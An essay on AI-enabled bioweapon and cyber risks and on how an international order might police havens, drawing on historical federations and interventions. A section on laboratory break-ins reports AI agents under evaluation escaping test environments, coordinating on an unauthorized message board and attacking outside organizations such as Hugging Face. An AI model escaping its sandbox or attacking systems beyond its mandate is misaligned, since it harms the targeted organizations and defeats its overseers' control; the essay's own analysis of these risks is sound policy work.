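The best direct test for biology is a randomized trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. In the summer of 2025, they had 153 novices attempt a series of laboratory tasks modelled on work with viruses. About half could use the AI models of the time, and the others had only the internet. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the whole series, which was the trial's main measure, and the difference was not significant.

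With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a large effect. By a standard calculation, the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about four-fifths or nearly tripling it. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five separate tasks, though those differences could be due to chance. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into virologists, but weak evidence about the few most talented people in a group like Aum. It is even weaker evidence about later models, which nobody seems to have tested in a comparable trial.

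The developers' own tests are more worrying but harder to interpret. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices seeking biological weapons. Those tests did not establish that the models would provide such help. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 goes further, saying that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", though Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. A well-resourced actor might be a government or a rich sect, but probably not a few people with a rented laboratory.

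There is more evidence of real use in hacking. Ding and Anderson cite the security company CrowdStrike, which said in October 2026 that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organizations in 14 countries. Epoch's researchers used GLM-5.3 to build working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, at about $1,000 each. They started from security fixes that Mozilla, Firefox's maker, had published but not yet delivered to users.

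Whether this adds up to a catastrophe is in dispute. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in the autumn of 2026 that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview, Anthropic's strongest hacking model in April, had leaked. His evidence was that GLM-5.3 had since reached that level and little had changed in the month after its release. A wave of critical vulnerabilities and reported hacks followed, which people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his view but admits he is nervous about it. He points out that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack, and that the trouble so far has mostly affected companies with large digital products.

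His prediction was about months, while a group planning a catastrophe may take years. But he is right to ask for evidence, because people have long predicted disaster from open models. Casper, Kamachee and colleagues (2026) note in *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* that developers and government institutes now consider such an attack a credible concern, though none had happened when they wrote.

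### Break-ins that began in the laboratories

The AI agents that broke into other organizations' systems in 2026 came from leading developers' own tests. In July, agents that OpenAI was evaluating for hacking ability escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorized message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three organizations' systems during misconfigured evaluations. Moonshot's Kimi K3 broke out of a test environment at AISI, though it did not try to enter other companies' websites.

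These developers and testers work in countries with capable police, not in weak or lawless states, and the governments there could have inspected their computers without crossing a border. As with Aum in Japan, the authorities had the power to intervene but didn't know there was anything to stop.

The comparison with Aum is limited because nobody at these organizations wanted the break-ins, which are evidence about accidents more than about small groups that intend to kill. Public reports are also skewed, since a well-known company under scrutiny may disclose an intrusion, while a criminal group in a haven has good reason to keep quiet. Even so, the developers get the most capable models first, often before the safeguards are complete, so a scheme that inspected only weak states would miss the places where new dangers are likely to appear.

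### What a few defenders can do for everyone

Besides trying to stop attacks before they happen, governments could make them fail or do less harm. Much of that work doesn't require every government's cooperation. Vaccines and software repairs are largely best-shot goods, which a few capable producers can supply to everyone.

Software is the most convincing example. In early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them as highly severe, which Anthropic says is almost a fifth as many as Mozilla fixed in all of 2025. Mozilla sent the fixes to hundreds of millions of users. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that in April, with access to Mythos Preview, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined. Users in Somalia could install the same fixes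 as users in Sweden, without an inspector having to visit either country.

Defenders also have a long-run advantage in software. A repair removes a flaw for good, and a program that people have stopped changing has a finite number of flaws. If defenders search thoroughly first, an attacker who gets the same AI model six months later will find fewer of them. Lambert expects the number of newly discovered vulnerabilities to level off eventually, but only after rising for a long time.

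A shared defence also gets around the problem of multiple havens. In the example where every small actor moves to the worst-policed state, 80 of 100 attempts succeed. Suppose defences make a fraction *d* of those attacks harmless:

harmful attacks = 80 × (1 − d)

With *d* at 90%, eight attacks would do harm, however many havens there are. Raising the worst state's policing to 90% would leave ten harmful attacks, and only if no second haven were just as bad. Nobody has a defence that good against a new pathogen, and the world might not survive even eight catastrophes. But this calculation shows why defence is attractive to anyone who doubts that every state will cooperate.

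The lag between closed and open models gives defenders time to prepare. AISI describes it as a window in which defenders can use the most capable closed systems before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. To prepare, defenders need to be told what is coming. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes that developers report dangerous abilities in their internal models to a government clearinghouse. It would pass each report to a group of specialists in the relevant field, such as hacking or biology, who would already have a response plan. Mehta would begin with a voluntary American pilot because neither of the two agencies he would put in charge has the power to require such reports.

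Defenders sometimes need open models themselves. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses* quotes an executive as saying that it couldn't get access to sufficiently capable closed models. A ban on publishing strong models would therefore hurt defenders too, unless the companies that own closed models shared them faster.

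### When the repair becomes the recipe

A published patch can show attackers where the flaw was. Working out the flaw from a patch used to take scarce skill, but Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could do much of the work on its own. It built 8 working attacks from 18 recent Firefox patches, and 8 attacks that gave full control of the machine from 21 patches to the core of Windows. Anyone who installs a patch late is now in more danger, and a surge in patches gives attackers more to study.

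Clem Delangue, head of Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. In The Next Web, Papadatos, a critic of open release, replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't. Both are partly right, because designing a defence is a best-shot task, but every hospital and company has to install it separately.

The WannaCry attack of May 2017 shows the difference between a defence that every organization must install and one that a single person can provide for everyone. The attack locked files on more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted roughly a third of England's hospital trusts. Microsoft had issued a fix two months earlier, but many organizations hadn't installed it. After thousands of them had failed to protect themselves, a British researcher halted most of the spread worldwide by registering a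 web address that the malicious program was checking.

Screening has a similar weakness. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer is asking for part of a dangerous pathogen, and a few specialists could write the checking software for all of them. But every supplier has to use it, because a customer rejected by one company can try another. Getting every supplier to screen is still easier than policing every territory, because there are far fewer DNA suppliers than places to hide.

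Biological defences also take longer to develop than software fixes. The fastest vaccine programme in history took about eleven months, from the publication of the Covid-19 virus's genome in January 2020 to the first authorization in December. Defenders can find a software flaw before anyone exploits it, but they can't finish a vaccine against a pathogen they haven't identified. If open models reached a dangerous level in biology four to seven months after closed ones, defenders wouldn't have time even to repeat the Covid-19 effort. Stockpiles of protective masks, better ventilation and early detection of outbreaks would help more, because they don't require defenders to predict the pathogen, but most take years to build up.

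### People without the defence

Attackers who can choose their targets will look for people the defence doesn't cover. Suppose a vaccine or a patch reaches 90% of the world and works perfectly. Attackers who strike at random will fail nine times in ten, but those who target the other 10% may succeed every time. A state can therefore be a weakest link because its own people are unprotected, even if it shelters no attackers.

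The people left exposed are likely to be poor. At the end of 2021, a year after the first Covid-19 vaccines, only about one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. A few producers could have protected everyone, but rich countries had bought most of the early supply, so at first the producers protected mainly their own populations and customers. Bengio and colleagues report a similar gap in access to AI, with over half the population using it in some countries and probably under 10% in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. A poor country has fewer computers to attack, but a clinic that depends on one old machine may have nobody to repair it.

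How much this matters to other countries depends on the weapon. A hacked power station in a poor country mainly harms that country, but a contagious disease can keep spreading among unprotected people and change until existing vaccines work less well against it. Rich countries therefore have a selfish reason to share their defences against disease.

Outsiders can also share a defence more easily than they can build a police force. Like the smallpox campaign, sharing a defence consists mostly of tasks that a visitor can check, such as supplying a clinic with vaccine or installing the latest security updates on its computers. But outsiders need access, which a government can refuse even when the vaccine is free, as the Taliban have done by banning door-to-door polio vaccination.

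## Can a common order correct a member without ruling it?

Officials who have come to stop a catastrophe may have to stay even if the country's government tells them to leave, whereas officials who bring vaccines to a poor country can go. Once officials override the government, they start to look like its rulers. Craig thinks this problem defeats Deudney's union of states that bind one another.

### Craig's charge

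The union Craig has in mind would have to disarm every nuclear power and then stop any state from secretly building a bomb. Bombs are small and easy to hide, and a single hidden arsenal could mortally threaten members that had disarmed. The union would therefore need strong powers to search and punish, and Craig thinks these would make it hierarchical, whatever it was called.

He also asks who would supply the force, and thinks only the United States could. In 2012 Deudney and John Ikenberry called for American power to spread liberal principles, which Craig takes as a sign that the order would be liberal and American-led. He expects Russia and China to refuse to join, as Stalin refused the Baruch Plan. A union without them would have to keep its own nuclear weapons under central command and aim them at the outsiders, much as the United States and its allies do now. It could wait for Russia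 and China to become liberal, but that might never happen. Coercing them through American nuclear superiority could start the war the union was meant to prevent.

Deudney answers, in a 2019 article quoted in *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security* (Lewis-Jones, 2025), that governments of every ideology want to survive. That makes them far more likely to accept verified cuts in their weapons than to create a central body and give it decisive military power. This is a fair reply to Craig's proposal, since Russia and China would have at least as much reason to refuse a world state. Deudney compares states in the nuclear age to eggs, which need a carton to keep them from colliding, but the comparison leaves open what the other members should do when one of them breaks the rules.

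Lewis-Jones also doubts that fear is enough to bring states into a common order. He argues that nuclear powers have come to see their arsenals as part of their identity, and that the routine of deterrence reassures them even though it endangers them. If he is right, some states will stay out even though joining would make them safer.

A union that only had to close havens in weak states would need much less force, because it could leave the great powers' arsenals alone. But it would correct only members that couldn't resist, and that part of Craig's charge is the hardest to answer.

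### Pettit on states that can't speak for their people

The best republican reply draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit. His *A republican law of peoples* sets two goals for peoples that already have representative states. The first is to arrange their relations so that none of them is dominated by another or by an international body. The second is to do whatever is "possible and productive" to help less fortunate peoples obtain representative states and join the same order. Pettit's *The Globalized Republican Ideal* applies the ban on domination to multinational corporations as well.

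According to Gädeke (2016), Pettit gives a claim against outside control only to states that are "fit to speak for their people". Ineffective and oppressive states have no such claim in their own right. On this view, a common order could interfere with an incapable or despotic host without wronging the host's government, as long as it respected the people and didn't become their new master.

Pettit also denies that all interference is domination. In one of his examples, a man who wants to drink less gives a friend the key to his alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only at 24 hours' notice. The friend then interferes with the man's choices, but on the man's own terms. A government that invites foreign police for six months, and can send them home after a month's notice, has made a similar arrangement.

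Gädeke objects in *The Domination of States* that outsiders who dominate even an unrepresentative state also dominate its people, because they take away the people's power to decide how to be governed. There are practical reasons to side with her, since powerful states would probably decide which governments are fit to speak for their people, and an ineffective government may have been elected.

Pettit's standard is also poorly suited to judging havens. It sorts states by how they treat their own people, but the danger of a haven depends on what a group can do there. Bostrom's privacy-loving democracy would easily meet the standard and might still shelter a group planning a catastrophe. A common order would do better to give every state a claim against domination and to interfere only to address a specific danger, which it must prove.

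### Fugitives and failing states in America

The United States faced a version of this problem under the Articles of Confederation, its first constitution. When Massachusetts troops scattered Shays' rebels in February 1787, the leaders escaped into neighbouring territory. The Articles obliged states to hand over anyone who had fled a charge of treason or felony, but states complied unevenly. Rhode Island's legislature voted down a motion to order arrests. About a hundred rebels gathered in New York and crossed back to plunder the Massachusetts town of Stockbridge. New York's governor led militia to the border only after this raid, and the rebels dispersed. Shays went to Vermont, which had declared itself independent in 1777 and wasn't a member of the union. Its governor told residents not to shelter the rebels but did little to enforce this.

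The Guarantee Clause dealt with a related fear, that a state might stop being a republic and endanger the others. The legal scholar Carolyn Shapiro, in *Democracy, Federalism, and the Guarantee Clause*, reads it as protection against spillovers, the effects of one state's laws and practices on other states. Hamilton had asked what a despotism in Massachusetts might do to the liberties of New Hampshire or Rhode Island. Shapiro also notes that the Constitution promises protection from invasion to "each" state but republican government to "every" state. On her reading, the clause protects both New Yorkers and New Jersey from what New York might become. A haven is a similar danger because it results from a failure inside one member that the others can't fully guard against on their own.

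But the federal government hardly used the clause. In the early 1840s Rhode Island still operated under a royal charter from 1663, and only men with at least $134 of land, and their eldest sons, could vote. Reformers held their own convention, won a large majority for a new constitution and elected Thomas Dorr governor, so the state had two governments, each claiming to be the republican one. President John Tyler declined to intervene directly, and Congress did nothing. In *Luther v. Borden* (1849), the Supreme Court refused to choose between the governments and left such questions to Congress and the president.

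Shapiro attributes this passivity to slavery. Tyler and Chief Justice Roger Taney were white southerners who didn't want anyone to use the clause against it. Meanwhile, slavery was producing severe spillovers in free states, which had to help return people who had escaped and couldn't protect their own Black residents from abduction. Congress made serious use of the clause only after the Civil War, when it refused to seat the defeated states' representatives until those states gave all men the vote. Refusing to seat representatives is a mild penalty, but the army was occupying those states at the time, so this is a poor example of correction without rule. The clause then fell into disuse again.

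Extradition between US states has a similar history. In 1859, Kentucky charged Willis Lago, a free Black man, with helping an enslaved woman escape. He was in Ohio, whose governor, William Dennison, refused to hand him over. In *Kentucky v. Dennison* (1861), the Supreme Court held that the governor had a duty to surrender Lago but that no federal court could make him do it. That remained the law for 126 years, but governors usually surrendered suspects anyway, since each expected to need the same favour. The court overruled the decision in *Puerto Rico v. Branstad* (1987), after Iowa refused to return a man charged with murder in Puerto Rico.

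Few people today wish Ohio had given Lago up. A common court that can make every member surrender suspects can also make them surrender people who have done nothing wrong. This is a good reason to restrict its warrants to a few offences that nearly every government already condemns, such as preparing a weapon of mass killing.

### Troops in Frankfurt, dismissals in India

The German Confederation, a league of nearly forty states founded in 1815, had much stronger powers over its members. Its assembly in Frankfurt, which Austria chaired, could send some members' troops into another state to make its government obey or to help it against a revolt. The Confederation's leading governments also worried about small groups. After a student stabbed the playwright August von Kotzebue to death in 1819, the members agreed to censor the press, supervise universities and set up a central commission to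 investigate revolutionaries. These measures were aimed partly at lenient members such as Saxe-Weimar.

In April 1833, about fifty people, many of them students, stormed two guardhouses in Frankfurt, hoping to start a revolution. The city's soldiers defeated them within hours. The Confederation nevertheless brought Austrian and Prussian troops into the city, and some remained until 1842.

Prussia was harder to discipline. In June 1866, after it sent troops into Austrian-run Holstein, the German Confederation's assembly voted to mobilize against it. Prussia declared the Confederation dissolved, defeated Austria and its allies in about seven weeks, and annexed Hanover, Hesse-Kassel, Nassau and Frankfurt, where the assembly had met. Hamilton had warned in *Federalist* 16 that coercing a strong member would mean civil war.

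India's national government has no rival of that kind among its states. If a state government can't govern constitutionally, Article 356 of the constitution lets the national government dismiss it and run the state directly, which Indians call President's Rule. Parliament has to approve within two months, and the measure lasts six months at a time, for up to three years. B. R. Ambedkar, who led the drafting of the constitution, hoped the article would never be used, but national governments had used it about 100 times by 1994. In 1977 a new national government dismissed nine state governments run by the Congress party, which it had just defeated. Congress returned to power in 1980 and dismissed nine run by its opponents.

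The Supreme Court restricted the practice in *S. R. Bommai v. Union of India* in March 1994. It held that:

- courts can examine the reasons for a dismissal and reinstate the government;
- a vote in the state assembly, rather than the governor's opinion, should settle whether a government still has a majority;
- the national government can't dissolve the assembly until Parliament has approved.

The court also upheld three dismissals that followed the destruction of a mosque at Ayodhya in 1992, so the power of dismissal remained usable. President's Rule became less than half as frequent over the next three decades. Weaker national governments that depended on regional parties probably caused some of the decline, but the court also used its new power in 2016, when it reinstated the government of Arunachal Pradesh more than five months after its removal.

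### Closing the inner doors

The Schengen countries of Europe have another way to deal with a weak member. These nearly thirty countries have abolished routine checks at their shared borders, so each relies on the others to guard the outer border. In 2015, more than 800,000 people reached Greece by sea, most of them fleeing war. Inspectors who visited that November found that Greek officials were failing to identify and register many of the arrivals.

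The other governments gave Greece three months to correct a list of problems, and they sent staff and money. In May 2016 they authorized Germany, Austria, Denmark, Sweden and Norway to keep checking travellers at some of their borders. Nobody took over the Greek coast, and the members worried about Greece protected themselves instead, like the islander in Brooks's example who builds a dike on the inland side of his plot.

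In December 2015 the European Commission proposed letting the European Union's border agency operate in a country that didn't want it there. National governments weakened the proposal. Under the final rules, their ministers can order an operation, but officers still need a plan agreed with the host country. If the host won't cooperate, the other members can reintroduce checks at their borders with it.

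The rules allowed the special checks for two years at most, and the authorization ended in November 2017. Germany and Austria then kept checks on other legal grounds. In 2022 the EU's highest court ruled that Austria couldn't extend its checks beyond six months without a new threat, but both countries were still stopping travellers in 2025. Isolation would also protect them much less from an AI haven, because a stolen model can cross a guarded border over the internet.

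### Foreign officers by consent

Outsiders usually try to help failing states by advising the government or running the country for a while. Krasner's *Sharing Sovereignty* calls these remedies "woefully inadequate". His *Building Democracy After Conflict* explains why leaders of such states often don't reform on their own. The states' borders are fixed, other states rarely destroy them, and their governments can live on foreign aid and exports of raw materials, so leaders have little need to bargain with their people. Krasner's alternative is shared sovereignty. *Introduction for Sovereignty Sharing in Fragile States* describes such arrangements as ones where the government consents to outsiders working beside local staff and holding powers normally reserved for state officials.

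Krasner and Risse (2014), in *External Actors State Building and Service Provision*, mention the Solomon Islands, whose elected government had lost control to armed gangs. In 2003 it delegated security and law enforcement to a mission led by Australia and New Zealand. Parliament approved the mission unanimously and could review it every year. A notorious militia leader surrendered within three weeks, and the mission eventually collected about 3,700 guns and stayed until 2017. The country had only about half a million people, and Australia supplied most of the money and many of the officers. This supports Craig's suspicion that someone powerful has to provide the force, but the smaller country could still have ended the arrangement.

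Guatemala's experience was less encouraging. From 2007, a UN-backed commission worked with local prosecutors to investigate corruption and organized crime. Their evidence helped bring down President Otto Pérez Molina in 2015. After the commission investigated a later president, Jimmy Morales, he refused to renew its mandate, which ended in 2019. A government can withdraw its consent just when an investigation reaches its own members.

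### Four tests of hegemonic intervention

The Austrian troops in Frankfurt and the Australian police in the Solomon Islands were both armed foreigners, so what separates these arrangements from hegemonic intervention is who controlled the forces.

The first test is who decides whether a state may intervene. If the state that wants to intervene also gives the permission, nobody else has checked its judgement. A vote is only a partial safeguard when that state can pressure most of the voters, as Austria and Prussia could in the German Confederation.

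It also matters whether the rule binds strong states. Frankfurt had to accept foreign troops after a failed attack by fifty people, but Prussia was able to destroy the German Confederation rather than obey it. A common order for AI would bind strong states only if the United States and China admitted the inspectors they want to send elsewhere. The AI agents that broke out of their test environments in 2026 belonged mostly to leading developers in those two countries, so exempting the United States and China would make the order less safe as well as less fair.

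The third test is who reviews the decision and whether the reviewer can undo it. India already required Parliament to approve the dismissal of a state government before 1994, but the party that ordered the dismissal often controlled Parliament too. Courts that could reinstate a government were a much better check.

Finally, a fixed end date for the intervention makes the intervening states justify staying past it, whereas without one the host has to find a way to make them leave. But a government may find new grounds when the old ones expire, as Germany's and Austria's border checks show.

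| Case | Who decided | Did the rule bind the strong? | Who could review it | When it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt, 1830s | An assembly led by Austria and Prussia | No | No independent court | No fixed date; troops stayed until 1842 |
| President's Rule before 1994 | The national government, then Parliament | It bound states, not the national government | Courts, but they seldom interfered | Six months, renewable |
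| President's Rule since 1994 | The same | The same | Courts that can reinstate a government | Six months, renewable |
| Schengen checks, 2016 | Ministers of the member states | On paper | EU courts | Two years at most, though some checks continued |
| Solomon Islands, 2003 | The host's own parliament | No; Australia accepted no such mission itself | The host's parliament | When the parties agreed, in 2017 |

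None of these arrangements clearly passes the second test. The other three tests are easier to pass but still matter to a weak state. Solomon Islanders, for example, couldn't send police to Australia, but they could vote for a politician who promised to send the Australians home.

### One laboratory, two governments

Suppose a dozen people have rented a laboratory outside the capital of a small country. They have a downloaded AI model, sixteen chips and a freezer of virus samples, and they will probably need four months to produce a contagious weapon. The country belongs to a common order that forbids this. The order can offer the country help, share officers with it, isolate it, or authorize others to seize the dangerous equipment.

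In the first version, the government wants the group gone but is incapable of removing it. It has no investigators who know what to look for in a laboratory, and the district police fear a local militia that protects the group. Training would take years, so the useful help is a team with test kits and protective suits.

The team can't arrest anyone, so the government asks for shared officers. Its parliament gives thirty foreign officers police powers for six months, limited to this group and its suppliers. A local judge signs the warrants, and local officers join the raid. The government keeps the details from the district police because a frightened sergeant could warn the group. The raid takes place in the fifth week, and a foreign laboratory destroys the samples. Isolating the country would have made matters worse by cutting the income of a government that was cooperating.

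This arrangement does well on three of the four tests. The host decided, its parliament can review the mission, and the officers' powers expire. But the officers might leave too early, since the militia is there and could protect another group. If the parliament wants them to stay, it has to vote again.

In the second version, the government is complicit. The interior minister invited the group because he wants a weapon to threaten a neighbouring country. He accepts the offer of help but does nothing. To avoid losing months this way, the order sets a requirement it can check. Inspectors must be able to enter the building within ten days, but the minister proposes a different building.

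He also refuses to share officers, so the members isolate the country. They stop sales of chips and laboratory supplies, freeze the minister's money abroad and screen travellers. The group already has what it needs, and sanctions rarely change a government's mind in a few weeks. But sanctions might still persuade other ministers, who may not have known about the plot and would not want their own accounts frozen. Screening travellers also makes it harder to carry the weapon out of the country.

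Suppose a panel of nine judges decides whether to authorize a seizure, and each judge recognizes a real plot 80% of the time and wrongly believes a false accusation 20% of the time. If they judge independently and six of the nine have to agree, the panel approves action against about 91% of real plots and only 0.3% of false ones, compared with 80% and 20% for a single judge. But if all nine rely on one intelligence report and can't question its source, their judgments aren't independent, and the panel may be little better than one judge.

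The panel approves in the seventh week. Its order covers the samples, the chips and the laboratory equipment, and names the people the force may arrest. The force has 72 hours, may not remove the government, and must publish a list of everything it takes. The country can claim compensation if the accusation proves false.

Syria came close to this kind of seizure in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. The United States threatened air strikes, and Syria agreed to give up its chemical weapons under international supervision. Inspectors and foreign ships removed about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals while President Bashar al-Assad stayed in power. But Syria hadn't declared everything. International investigators blamed its government for another sarin attack in 2017, which killed more than 80 people.

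The force in the imagined case might face the same problem, because there could be a second freezer in another town. It can't seize what the group has learned, and somebody may have copied the model. If the army defends the laboratory, a three-day raid could become a war. Even if the raid succeeds, the minister keeps his job and may invite another group next year. The other members could remove him only by deciding who governs the country, so an order that refuses to rule its members has to accept that it may need to intervene again.

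### Where the ladder breaks

The complicit case took seven of the sixteen available weeks. If better AI reduced the group's work to three weeks, the weapon would be ready before the judges had finished. The order could let three judges authorize an emergency freeze that lapses after 14 days unless the full panel confirms it, much as India's Parliament reviews President's Rule after it has begun. This is reasonable for equipment, such as a sealed freezer or a box of chips, because the order can return it. Emergency powers should still cover less than ordinary ones, because some harms, such as the death of a guard in a raid, can't be reversed.

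A veto would fail in a different way, by blocking action against real plots. If all nine judges had to agree, the panel would approve action against only about 13% of real plots (0.8⁹), even if every judge was honest. If a government with a veto was protecting the host, the panel would approve none. Yet the great powers may not join without a veto, judging by the argument over the Baruch Plan. They might accept one that covered only action on their own territory. The order could then act in most of the world, but it would openly fail the second test.

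A member that defects with nuclear weapons can block the order even if it has no veto. North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Sanctions have made it poorer, but no group of states is likely to send a force to seize its warheads. If it sheltered a group with a catastrophic weapon, other states could threaten retaliation, screen what left the country and strengthen their own defences. Craig's charge is right about this case. The order would need overwhelming force to correct such a member, and even then the attempt might cause a nuclear war. The best chance to act is before the state is armed, so an order should treat blocked inspections as urgent and not wait for a formal withdrawal.

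A state that never joined has not agreed to any of these rules, so the panel would have no more authority there than Massachusetts had in Vermont. The Security Council can bind every UN member, but any permanent member could veto action. Without the Council's authorization, the threatened states would have to claim self-defence against a host that was "unwilling or unable" to act. They could still submit their evidence to the panel, accept its time limit and compensate for mistakes. Those steps would make the intervention less arbitrary, although the host would have had no part in choosing the judges.

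The easier course is to give outsiders a reason to join before an emergency. Vermont joined the union in 1791, four years after Shays had taken refuge there. It had first agreed to pay New York $30,000 to settle a long dispute over land. Once in the union, it had the same duty as its neighbours to hand over fugitives.
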